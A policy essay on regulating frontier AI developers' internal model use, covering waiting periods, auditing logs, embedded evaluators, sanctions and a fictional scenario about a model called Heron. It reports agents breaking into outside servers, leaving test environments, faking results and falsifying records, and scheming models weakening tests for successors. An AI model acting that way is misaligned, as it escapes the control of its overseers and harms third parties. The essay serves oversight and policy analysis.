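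A short wait becomes stricter as development gets faster. If a company produces a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which each model can help build its successor. If the interval between models fell to 28 days, the wait would take up half of it. If it fell to 14 days, no model could help build its immediate successor. This makes a short wait useful as a speed limit, since it restricts development little now and would restrict it most in the runaway case that Amodei wants to prevent.

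A wait of 10 or 14 days is short for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A 14-day wait contains 10 business days, and a 10-day wait contains 6 to 8. METR's work on GPT-5 took about three weeks. Testing earlier checkpoints would help, but the final model can differ from them. A wait also achieves little if the company may proceed regardless of the results, so it should end only when the safety case for the next tier is ready.

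A nine-month wait would leave plenty of time for testing, and by then many models would have had months of public use. But if Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, American researchers would be using weaker models for AI research than their Chinese competitors could. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to distil or steal. That would narrow the disadvantage but probably not remove it. A wait of 60 to 90 days seems easier to defend for a country acting alone.

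### Europe's rules for genetically modified organisms

The European Union has regulated a technology both before and after its release. Since 1990, it has had one law for work with genetically modified microbes in closed facilities and another for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. The current versions are Directive 2009/41/EC on contained use and Directive 2001/18/EC on deliberate release.

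Before contained use, a laboratory assesses the risks and puts the work in one of four classes, from negligible risk to high risk. It must notify the authorities before it first uses a site for this kind of work. After that, it can do work in the lowest class without notifying them again if it keeps a record of its assessments. Low-risk work needs a notification and sometimes a wait of up to 45 days. Moderate-risk or high-risk work needs the authorities' written consent, which can take up to 90 days at a new site. If the laboratory isn't sure which class applies, it must normally use the stricter precautions.

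The laboratory must review its assessment if it has reason to think the assessment or the containment is no longer adequate. It must also tell the authority immediately about an accident, meaning a significant unintended release that could be hazardous, even if nobody has fallen ill.

A laboratory with permission for contained use needs separate consent to plant a modified crop in a field trial, and another consent to sell it. The release directive describes a gradual process in which a developer loosens containment and increases the scale only if the earlier steps indicate that it is safe to continue.

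Much of this would transfer to AI. A developer could register its sites once and keep its own records when using low-tier models. It would have to notify the regulator about agents that work independently, and get consent before using a model for AI research. The release decision would remain separate, so a company could not argue that a model needs no permission because it is never sold, or that approval for internal use entitles it to sell the model.

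The comparison is weaker on classification, because biologists often know a microbe's relatives and how it spreads, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until people have worked with it. Unlike a microbe, a model may also help design its successor and repair the systems that contain it. Model uses would therefore have to change tiers more often than microbes change classes, and the stricter tier should apply while there is doubt.

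### Evasion, emergencies and safety research

The easiest way to avoid these rules is to describe ordinary work as testing. A developer under a 60-day wait could enrol half its engineers as "testers" and keep the code they produced. The law should allow testing to begin at once but forbid the company from using the results for other work. Companies can label code with the model that wrote it, so an auditor could look for code from a model still in its waiting period. Another warning sign would be a large rise in the computing power logged as testing whenever a new model appeared.

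Companies could also exploit the starting date. If the wait begins when training ends, a company could use a late checkpoint while training continues. It could also train an old model on a new model's answers, which would give the old model some of the new abilities while it kept its earlier date. Any further training should therefore restart the wait, with a quick exemption for small repairs if testers can show that the model has not become more capable. Two developers might also agree to use each other's newest models, so a limit on AI research should cover every model a company uses, whoever made it.

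Genuine emergencies will occur. For example, a company under attack might want to use its newest model to find and repair the flaw before the intruders do more damage. A senior manager could authorise that use in writing for a single defensive task and notify the regulator within a day. The permission would expire after three days unless the regulator extended it. Being behind a competitor should not qualify as an emergency. The regulator could publish how often each company uses the exception, to expose any company that evades the rule by declaring an emergency every month.

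Safety research is the hardest case. Researchers need early access to a new model to find out whether it deceives people or cheats, and every delay leaves them less time before others start using it. A wait that exempts safety testing, as Wang's does, avoids most of this problem. But researchers also use models to write code, run experiments and interpret results, and a strict nine-month lag would leave them with much weaker tools when people want safety work to catch up.

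Exempting everything with a safety purpose would be a mistake, however. Stix and colleagues warn about scheming models that replace safety researchers, and a model that helps design the tests for its successor is well placed to weaken them. Safety researchers should be free to study a new model from the first day, but they should get help with the experiments from an older model that they know better.

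## Checking what developers report

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but they can check very little of what a company says about one it keeps in-house. They may learn that the company is buying chips or using more electricity, but they can't tell much from either about what the model does. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents because the agents broke into its systems, and the Australian government did not notice when a model wrote files to one of the government's servers.

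A regulator therefore depends heavily on what the developer reports, which may be incomplete even if the developer is honest. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of only a few cases. To check such accounts, officials need evidence from people or records that the developer doesn't fully control.

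### Ways to see inside a developer

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic summaries | The developer's own view of its risks and safeguards | Every few months | The developer leaves out whatever it did not look for |
| Incident reports | A particular failure | Hours to weeks after the developer finds it | The developer misses the failure or decides that it doesn't qualify |
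| Whistleblowers | What staff know and managers have not reported | At any time, often late | Staff fear dismissal, or know only their own part of the work |
| Outside auditors | Whether the developer's records match its reports | Usually once a year | The developer picks the auditor or the records |
| Embedded evaluators | How the developer trains, tests and uses its models | Days to months | The developer limits their access or ends it |
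| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | As soon as they visit | The government has too few of them, or they lack the expertise |
| Compute providers' records | Who used how many chips, where and when | Days to a month | The records don't reveal what the chips were doing, and large developers may own their data centres |

Summaries are more useful if an outsider can read the full version. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed, so the review probably also improved the report.

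Incident reports can also prompt closer scrutiny. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

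Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen not to report, but they are easy to discourage. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make evaluators' work harder, whoever is right about the dismissals. California's law protects certain disclosures to the authorities and within the company, so it may not protect an engineer who answers a private evaluator's question.

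Compute records can show that a developer's list of runs is incomplete, though not whether a model misbehaved. Suppose a data-centre operator bills a developer for 100,000 chips over 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the developer's list accounts for 65 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the other 7 million chip-hours could have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a substantial reinforcement learning run. An official would know to ask about the gap, which repairs and idle time might explain.

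### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has already tried examining several developers at once. Its Frontier Risk Report, dated 19 May 2026 in METR's *Featured Research*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models in-house. METR could read the models' chains of thought, and companies privately told it about some incidents. One of its staff also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic.

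The exercise ran through February and March, so even the newest evidence was about seven weeks old when METR published the report. METR first wrote a private report for each company. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, explains that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. Readers have to trust that the missing evidence supports the public report's conclusions.

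METR's main finding was that agents used inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have kept a large one going if the company was determined to stop it.

METR considers this kind of periodic review much more promising for the risk of misaligned models than assessing one model on its release. That seems right for models that may never have a release date, but a review every few months can miss a great deal. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised note on 12 May, after the period METR had examined and a week before it published. The break-in had already happened by the time of METR's second exercise, which its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates to August to October 2026. The main argument for putting evaluators inside the companies is that someone has to be watching between reviews.

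### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised to match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

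As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

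A week later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

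METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

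The first result came on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing, but they can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the estimate.

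OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. METR is carrying out two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another AI evaluator, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

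This access is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI selects which staff Apollo's team may interview, and the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams, and that METR's work at OpenAI is less extensive than METR had proposed.

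Apollo's terms for publication are better than its terms for access. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

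thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, which is fair. Nothing obliged OpenAI to do even this much, though, and nothing obliges either company to continue.

### How many runs an auditor has to read

Suppose a developer logged 20,000 internal runs last quarter, and 2% of them broke a rule. An auditor picks 100 at random and reads them. Each has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the auditor reads 150, the chance of finding no breaches falls to 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%.

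Rarer breaches require far more reading. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs a sample of roughly 3 runs divided by the breach rate. At the 8% rate that AISI observed, about 36 runs would be enough, but a rate of one in a thousand would require about 3,000. If each log took an hour to read, a team of six would need 12 or 13 working weeks to read 3,000, practically the whole quarter.

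This assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, perhaps because agents have falsified the records, the detectable breach rate is 1%, and a sample of 150 has a 22% chance of revealing no breaches.

These calculations don't hold if the developer chooses the sample. A developer that knows which runs broke the rule can hand over 150 clean ones, or 1,000, and the auditor will find nothing however carefully they read.

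An honest developer can also distort the sample, for example by supplying logs from the teams that keep the best records. Suppose a developer has 50 projects of equal size, and all the breaches happened in one of them. An auditor who checks five projects at random has a 90% chance of missing it, no matter how many logs they read in each. The METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI had a milder problem with incomplete records. According to Reuters, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps.

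To prevent this, the developer should give the auditor a complete list of runs before the auditor draws the sample, with a fingerprint of each log so that nobody can swap or edit one unnoticed. The auditor can compare the list with the total chip-hours to look for missing runs. It also makes sense to read every run that the developer's monitors flagged, in addition to the random sample, because the auditor can't tell from flagged runs how often the monitors miss something.

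Real logs also avoid one weakness of staged tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test settings. Last quarter's logs show an auditor what the models actually did at work, but they are a weaker guide to next quarter, when the company may be using different models.

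### Independence and trade secrets

Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good its staff are.

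METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies to keep inviting it back. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. The admission is to their credit, and it suggests that even scrupulous evaluators soften their reports when access is voluntary.

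A legal right of access for outside evaluators would help more than a rule about who pays them. US bank and nuclear regulators get most of their funding from fees on the companies they supervise. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, so it has less leverage over them than a developer has over an unpaid evaluator who has access only by invitation.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same fact, such as the computing power used in a training run, can matter to both a competitor and a risk assessor. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry ideas to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having the company's employees observe evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation would probably make staff less willing to talk. The ban on simultaneous work is more reasonable for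 individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would be a serious problem, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Giving a regulator the full report and the public a redacted one could settle part of this dispute. Officials would then know what the company had removed and could challenge any redaction that hid a danger without protecting a real secret. The evaluator should decide what goes into the full report, and the company should have to justify each cut in the public version.

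### Evaluators as a security risk

Each evaluator with access is another person an attacker can target. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and evaluators need to see much of it.

METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running agents on a personal server, with an app that stopped checking who was logging in without warning the researcher. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it found that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle.

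The damage was small, partly because METR kept its sensitive work separate. The incidents still show that an evaluator can be an easier target than the developer, which has far more money to spend on security. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced this risk by having evaluators work on-site. Evaluators who use the company's computers have no copies of their own to lose, but the company may be able to watch what they read. The agreement should therefore forbid such monitoring except to investigate a suspected leak, and should give evaluators a private channel to the regulator.

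### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get larger teams of examiners and have procedures that have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

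Large teams of examiners miss things too. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by one of its London units. Two agencies had roughly 110 examiners inside the bank, according to press reports at the time, but none of them worked in that unit's offices. The regulators had put their people where they thought the risk was. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by watching the team that trains the main model while a small research group runs a dangerous experiment.

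The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, and visiting specialists support them. METR's team at Anthropic is three times as large, but a developer may change a model every day, while a reactor changes little from year to year and engineers know its design in detail.

Nuclear inspectors also have better access. Federal rules entitle them to immediate, "unfettered" access to the plant, equivalent to that of regular employees and subject to security and safety procedures. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. This is close to the access Altman promised, except that the rules require plant owners to grant it. Inspectors normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. An AI regulator would probably need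 to rotate its inspectors sooner, although it would lose some knowledge of the company with each move.

### Money and people

Governments have few people who could do this work. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute said it had £66 million a year in funding. Congress gave its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Both budgets may have changed since. They pay for research and testing, and neither institute has teams of resident inspectors. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

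Suppose a government ran a resident programme with 20 examiners in each of five developers, at $500,000 a year per examiner to cover competitive salaries, secure offices and support. The programme would cost $50 million a year, five times that American budget. Using 100,000 chips for one week at $3 an hour each costs about the same, so the developers could easily afford a fee to pay for it.

Finding the 100 examiners would be harder. They would need to understand how developers train models, recognise when a test has failed, and interpret the records of thousands of agents. The companies they would inspect are trying to hire the same people. The report on California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues gives some idea of how small the field is. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives developers' reports. A third works at Transluce,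 which is now assessing OpenAI, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Strict rules against conflicts of interest would exclude many of the best candidates for examiner. A former OpenAI employee, for example, may know where to look inside another developer. More practical rules would bar examiners from holding shares in any developer, from examining former employers for a few years, and from joining a company they have examined until a waiting period has passed. Senior US bank examiners already face a one-year wait of this kind.

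Training enough people would take years, but a government could begin by placing two or three officials with each team of private evaluators. The officials would learn how the developers work while the evaluators did most of the technical analysis. Their presence would also make it harder for a company to quietly end an inconvenient assessment.

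## Enforcing the rules when no release is pending

When an examiner finds a breach, the regulator needs a way to make the developer stop. This is easy if the developer has a product waiting for release, because the regulator can withhold approval. The developer has to supply the evidence, and it loses money every day it waits for a decision. If no product is waiting, the regulator has to build the case, and any delay helps the developer.

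### Why a developer might not apply

A developer will seek approval only if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of approval, *V* is how much more the model would earn if released than if kept in-house, and *C* is the cost of the review. *V* is large for a model that would sell well and small for one mainly useful for speeding up the company's own research. It could be negative if release would let competitors distil the model.

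Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer an extra $300 million and the review costs $100 million. With a 60% chance of approval, applying brings in $180 million on average, more than the review costs, so the developer applies. If a stricter regulator cuts the chance to 30%, the average falls to $90 million, less than the review costs. The developer then keeps the model in-house, perhaps until a successor replaces it, and outsiders may never learn that it exists.

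A more valuable model would still reach the regulator, but later. If release would add $2 billion, the developer should apply even with a 30% chance of approval, and reapply after each refusal. If each round takes three months and has the same chance *p* of approval, the average wait is 3/*p* months, or 5 months at 60% and 10 months at 30%. The developer can use the model internally throughout.

These calculations leave out a benefit of strictness. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a firm tests more when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A developer that can make its model safer at a reasonable cost will do so, which raises *p* again. The stricter veto backfires mainly when the developer can't meet the standard or has little need to sell.

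### Making approval depend on earlier conduct

The simplest remedy is to let the regulator consider how the developer behaved before applying for release. A company that trained a model in a poorly secured sandbox, or left its weights without adequate protection, would then face a delay or refusal even if the finished model passed its tests.

Delaying a company's next product could be a heavy sanction. If the product would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would hold back $300 million, although some customers would wait and buy it later. Drug companies have a similar reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell explain that these companies' newest products earn the most, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals, and a good reputation with the regulator can make those approvals faster and more likely.

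The pressure on a company weakens once it has approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI regulator should therefore require repairs before approval rather than accept a promise to make them afterwards.

Delays can also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. Suppose a company expects a 30-day delay if it reports a breach and a 120-day delay if it hides the breach and the regulator discovers it. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the breach leads to an average delay of 24 days, so the company does better by staying silent. Raising the 120-day delay to 180 days increases that average to 36 days and makes reporting the better choice.

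The threat of a delayed release gives a regulator no leverage over a model that the developer never plans to sell. The regulator could get around this by considering the company's whole record when deciding whether to approve its other models. The main OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype, but the company was also preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it launched less than two months later. A regulator could have delayed Astra until OpenAI fixed its containment.

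That would still leave out a laboratory that sells nothing and a company that values its research lead more than its next product. Delaying Astra's release would also have given OpenAI more time to use it privately, unless the regulator had restricted internal use at the same time.

### The other sanctions

The remaining sanctions don't depend on a pending release. They differ in how much officials must prove and how easily officials could misuse them.

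| Sanction | What officials need to prove | Speed | Risk of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fine | That the company broke a rule, usually on the balance of probabilities | Months or years | Low to moderate: officials could pursue trivial faults at a company they dislike |
| Daily penalty | The same, and how long the breach lasted | Months to collect, but the bill grows daily | Moderate: officials could refuse to accept that the company has complied |
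| Stop order | Whatever the law requires, from a broken permit condition to an imminent catastrophe | Hours | High: officials could shut down a critic or help a competitor |
| Court injunction | Enough to persuade a judge | Days or weeks, sometimes hours | Lower: an independent judge decides |
| Personal liability | For a crime, usually knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt | Years | Moderate: the threat of prosecution could silence executives |
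| Loss of compute | A serious breach, and which chips the company is using | Hours or days if a provider cooperates | High: customers may lose service too |
| Loss of a company licence | Serious or repeated breaches, normally after a hearing | Months | Very high: officials could close the company |

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill with emergency powers over internal use, relies on stop orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days, with renewals. Either order could be limited to certain uses of a model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, both would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Without the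 rule on later models, a developer could copy a halted model's abilities into a new model and keep using them.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident. It covers only companies that offer the system to third parties, and it doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. As worded, it probably wouldn't, even though the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in that attack.

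Personal liability can reach someone who took a risk but left before the company was penalised for it. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to 10 years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order. Representative Jayapal's charter framework would make executives certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim that safety was somebody else's job. But perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an executive might prefer not to hear bad news. The certificate should therefore also confirm that specific people made specific checks.

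Cutting off compute works best when another company owns the chips, but the largest developers increasingly run their own data centres. Jayapal's framework would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. She wants this to promote competition, but it would also make every developer rely on an outside supplier, which officials could order to cut off the developer's compute.

Her framework would also let inspectors trigger a shutdown directly, and companies would need to renew their charters every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate. Officials might rarely impose a penalty as severe as losing that right, and members of Congress could vote based more on politics than on safety. The framework also leaves open what happens to the model weights, which somebody would still have to guard or delete after a company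 closed.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. If the gain is *G* and the chance of detection is *q*, the penalty has to exceed *G*/*q* to deter it. For a gain of $50 million and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million / 0.2 = $250 million.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. If a violation has a 20% chance of being detected, a single $1 million penalty deters only violations that would gain the developer less than $200,000. The table compares the maximum penalties in several laws and bills.

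| Maximum penalty | What it takes to reach $250 million |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 250 violations |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million a day for very large developers that break assessment rules | 250 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act: $2 million a day | 125 days |
| FRONTIER Act: $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | 25 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act: $20 million a day for defying an order | 12.5 days |
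| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Turnover of about $8.3 billion |

The maximum European fine for general-purpose models is 3% of the developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in turnover could owe $1.2 billion, while a laboratory with no sales would owe at most €15 million. Spending on computing power would be a better basis for fining such a laboratory.

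The total of a daily penalty depends on when the count starts. Suppose a company secretly uses a model for 125 days and gains $400,000 a day, or $50 million. A penalty of $2 million a day from the first day comes to $250 million, enough to cancel the expected gain. If the count starts only when officials order the company to stop, the company can obey at once, pay nothing and keep the $50 million. High daily rates for defying orders therefore work well to make companies obey, but they don't punish what happened before the order.

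Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If officials caught half of all breaches, a $100 million fine would be enough in this example. They would also have to estimate the gain from a breach, which is much harder for research than for sales. Nobody knows what a three-month lead in AI is worth, but if it were $2 billion, the fine would have to be $10 billion at a 20% chance of detection. Few legislatures would allow a fine that large, and many developers couldn't pay it.

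It may be easier to take away what a developer gains by breaking the rules. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. An AI regulator could likewise order a developer to delete checkpoints trained in breach of the rules. Staff would still remember what they had learned, so the regulator should also impose a fine.

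### Speed against protection from misuse

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, sets a high bar for stopping a model. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to stop a model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

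Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said Anthropic's draft AI safety bill made him "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). LawAI's Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths and damage, though it covers more kinds of danger. The larger difference is that it lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision later. The developer can ask the Secretary for a hearing, but no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a company could lose 45 days of work without a judge reviewing whether the evidence was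 sufficient.

Anthropic has reason to fear this kind of power. The export controls that led it to shut down Fable in June also covered its model Mythos 5. Both models were unavailable for 19 days, going by the dates in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic didn't challenge the controls in court. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. In a separate dispute, Anthropic argued that officials had labelled it a supply chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism of the Pentagon. Faegre Drinker reports that a federal court blocked that label and an order to stop using Anthropic's technology, finding both likely unlawful.

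Both bills try to prevent a repeat of June by making their own procedure the only way to halt a model over this kind of risk. The FRONTIER Act applies this limit even to the President. But an official could still halt a model by citing another reason, such as espionage.

Requiring a judge's order needn't be slow, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The larger problem is that Commerce would have to prove imminent mass harm, which is hard to show before it happens, and the company holds most of the evidence about an in-house model. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days and might not have met that standard even while it was under way.

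Anthropic has since promised to reassess the thresholds and clarify its approach to blocking models, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Those two conditions would be much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

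Longer stops should also require stronger proof. If a stop leaves 100,000 chips idle at a cost of about $7 million a day, seven days cost $49 million, which is worth paying to remove a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster. Ninety days cost $630 million, which is worth paying only if the chance is at least 63%. These figures leave out deaths and the loss of a competitive lead, but they suggest a reasonable compromise in which a regulator could order a stop of up to seven days on preliminary evidence and a judge would have to approve anything longer.

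The regulator should also be able to stop a developer from using a model internally if the developer has broken a condition of approval. For example, an inspector can show from access records that a model had a forbidden internet connection, without having to predict how many people the model might have killed.

### A model that never reaches the market

Suppose the United States has adopted rules of the kind described here, with an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. A fictional company, Northmoor, wants to build a model called Heron for its own AI research and has no plan to sell it.

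On 1 March Northmoor notifies the regulator that it plans a 35-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The notice names the data centre, the tools Heron will have and an engineer who can halt the run at any hour. The run may begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects.

An outside security team accredited by the regulator spends part of March trying to steal an older model from the same system. The team finds that researchers can copy checkpoints to a poorly protected server. The regulator tells Northmoor that it will put the run on hold unless the company fixes the problem. Northmoor fixes it on 28 March, the team checks the repair, and pre-training starts on 31 March.

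By late June Heron has finished reinforcement learning, and Northmoor wants it to launch experiments and grade other models. This is the most sensitive kind of internal use, so an outside reviewer has to accept the safety case before the regulator can approve it. On 1 July the regulator approves Heron for use by 50 researchers but forbids internet access and any changes to the monitoring software.

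In August one team gives its Heron agents internet access so they can fetch research papers. The team's manager knows this breaks the conditions but tells nobody. On 12 September an agent enters a university's server. Northmoor's security staff notice within an hour and shut down that agent, but they don't yet know about the others. They report the intrusion to the regulator, the FBI and the university.

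An embedded evaluator checks the network records the next morning and finds that the whole team has had internet access for 40 days. The regulator orders Northmoor to stop all tool-using Heron agents for seven days. The order lets security staff investigate and requires the company to preserve the weights and records. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is near, because the records show that Northmoor broke a condition of its approval.

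The regulator then asks a federal judge for another 60 days. Northmoor replies that most of its researchers followed the rules and that a competitor is close behind. On 20 September the judge grants the regulator 30 days for agents with tools but lets researchers use Heron for advice, since nobody has shown that this is dangerous.

The Justice Department estimates that Northmoor gained $50 million from the forbidden work and that the chance of discovery was about 20%, so it asks the court for a $260 million penalty. It seeks nothing extra for the intrusion, which Northmoor reported promptly. The manager faces a separate investigation for signing a false compliance statement in August.

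On 20 October the outside security team confirms that Heron can no longer reach the internet. The regulator lets Heron propose code again, with a person approving each change, but not launch experiments. Northmoor also has to delete two checkpoints of its next model, which Heron helped to train during those 40 days.
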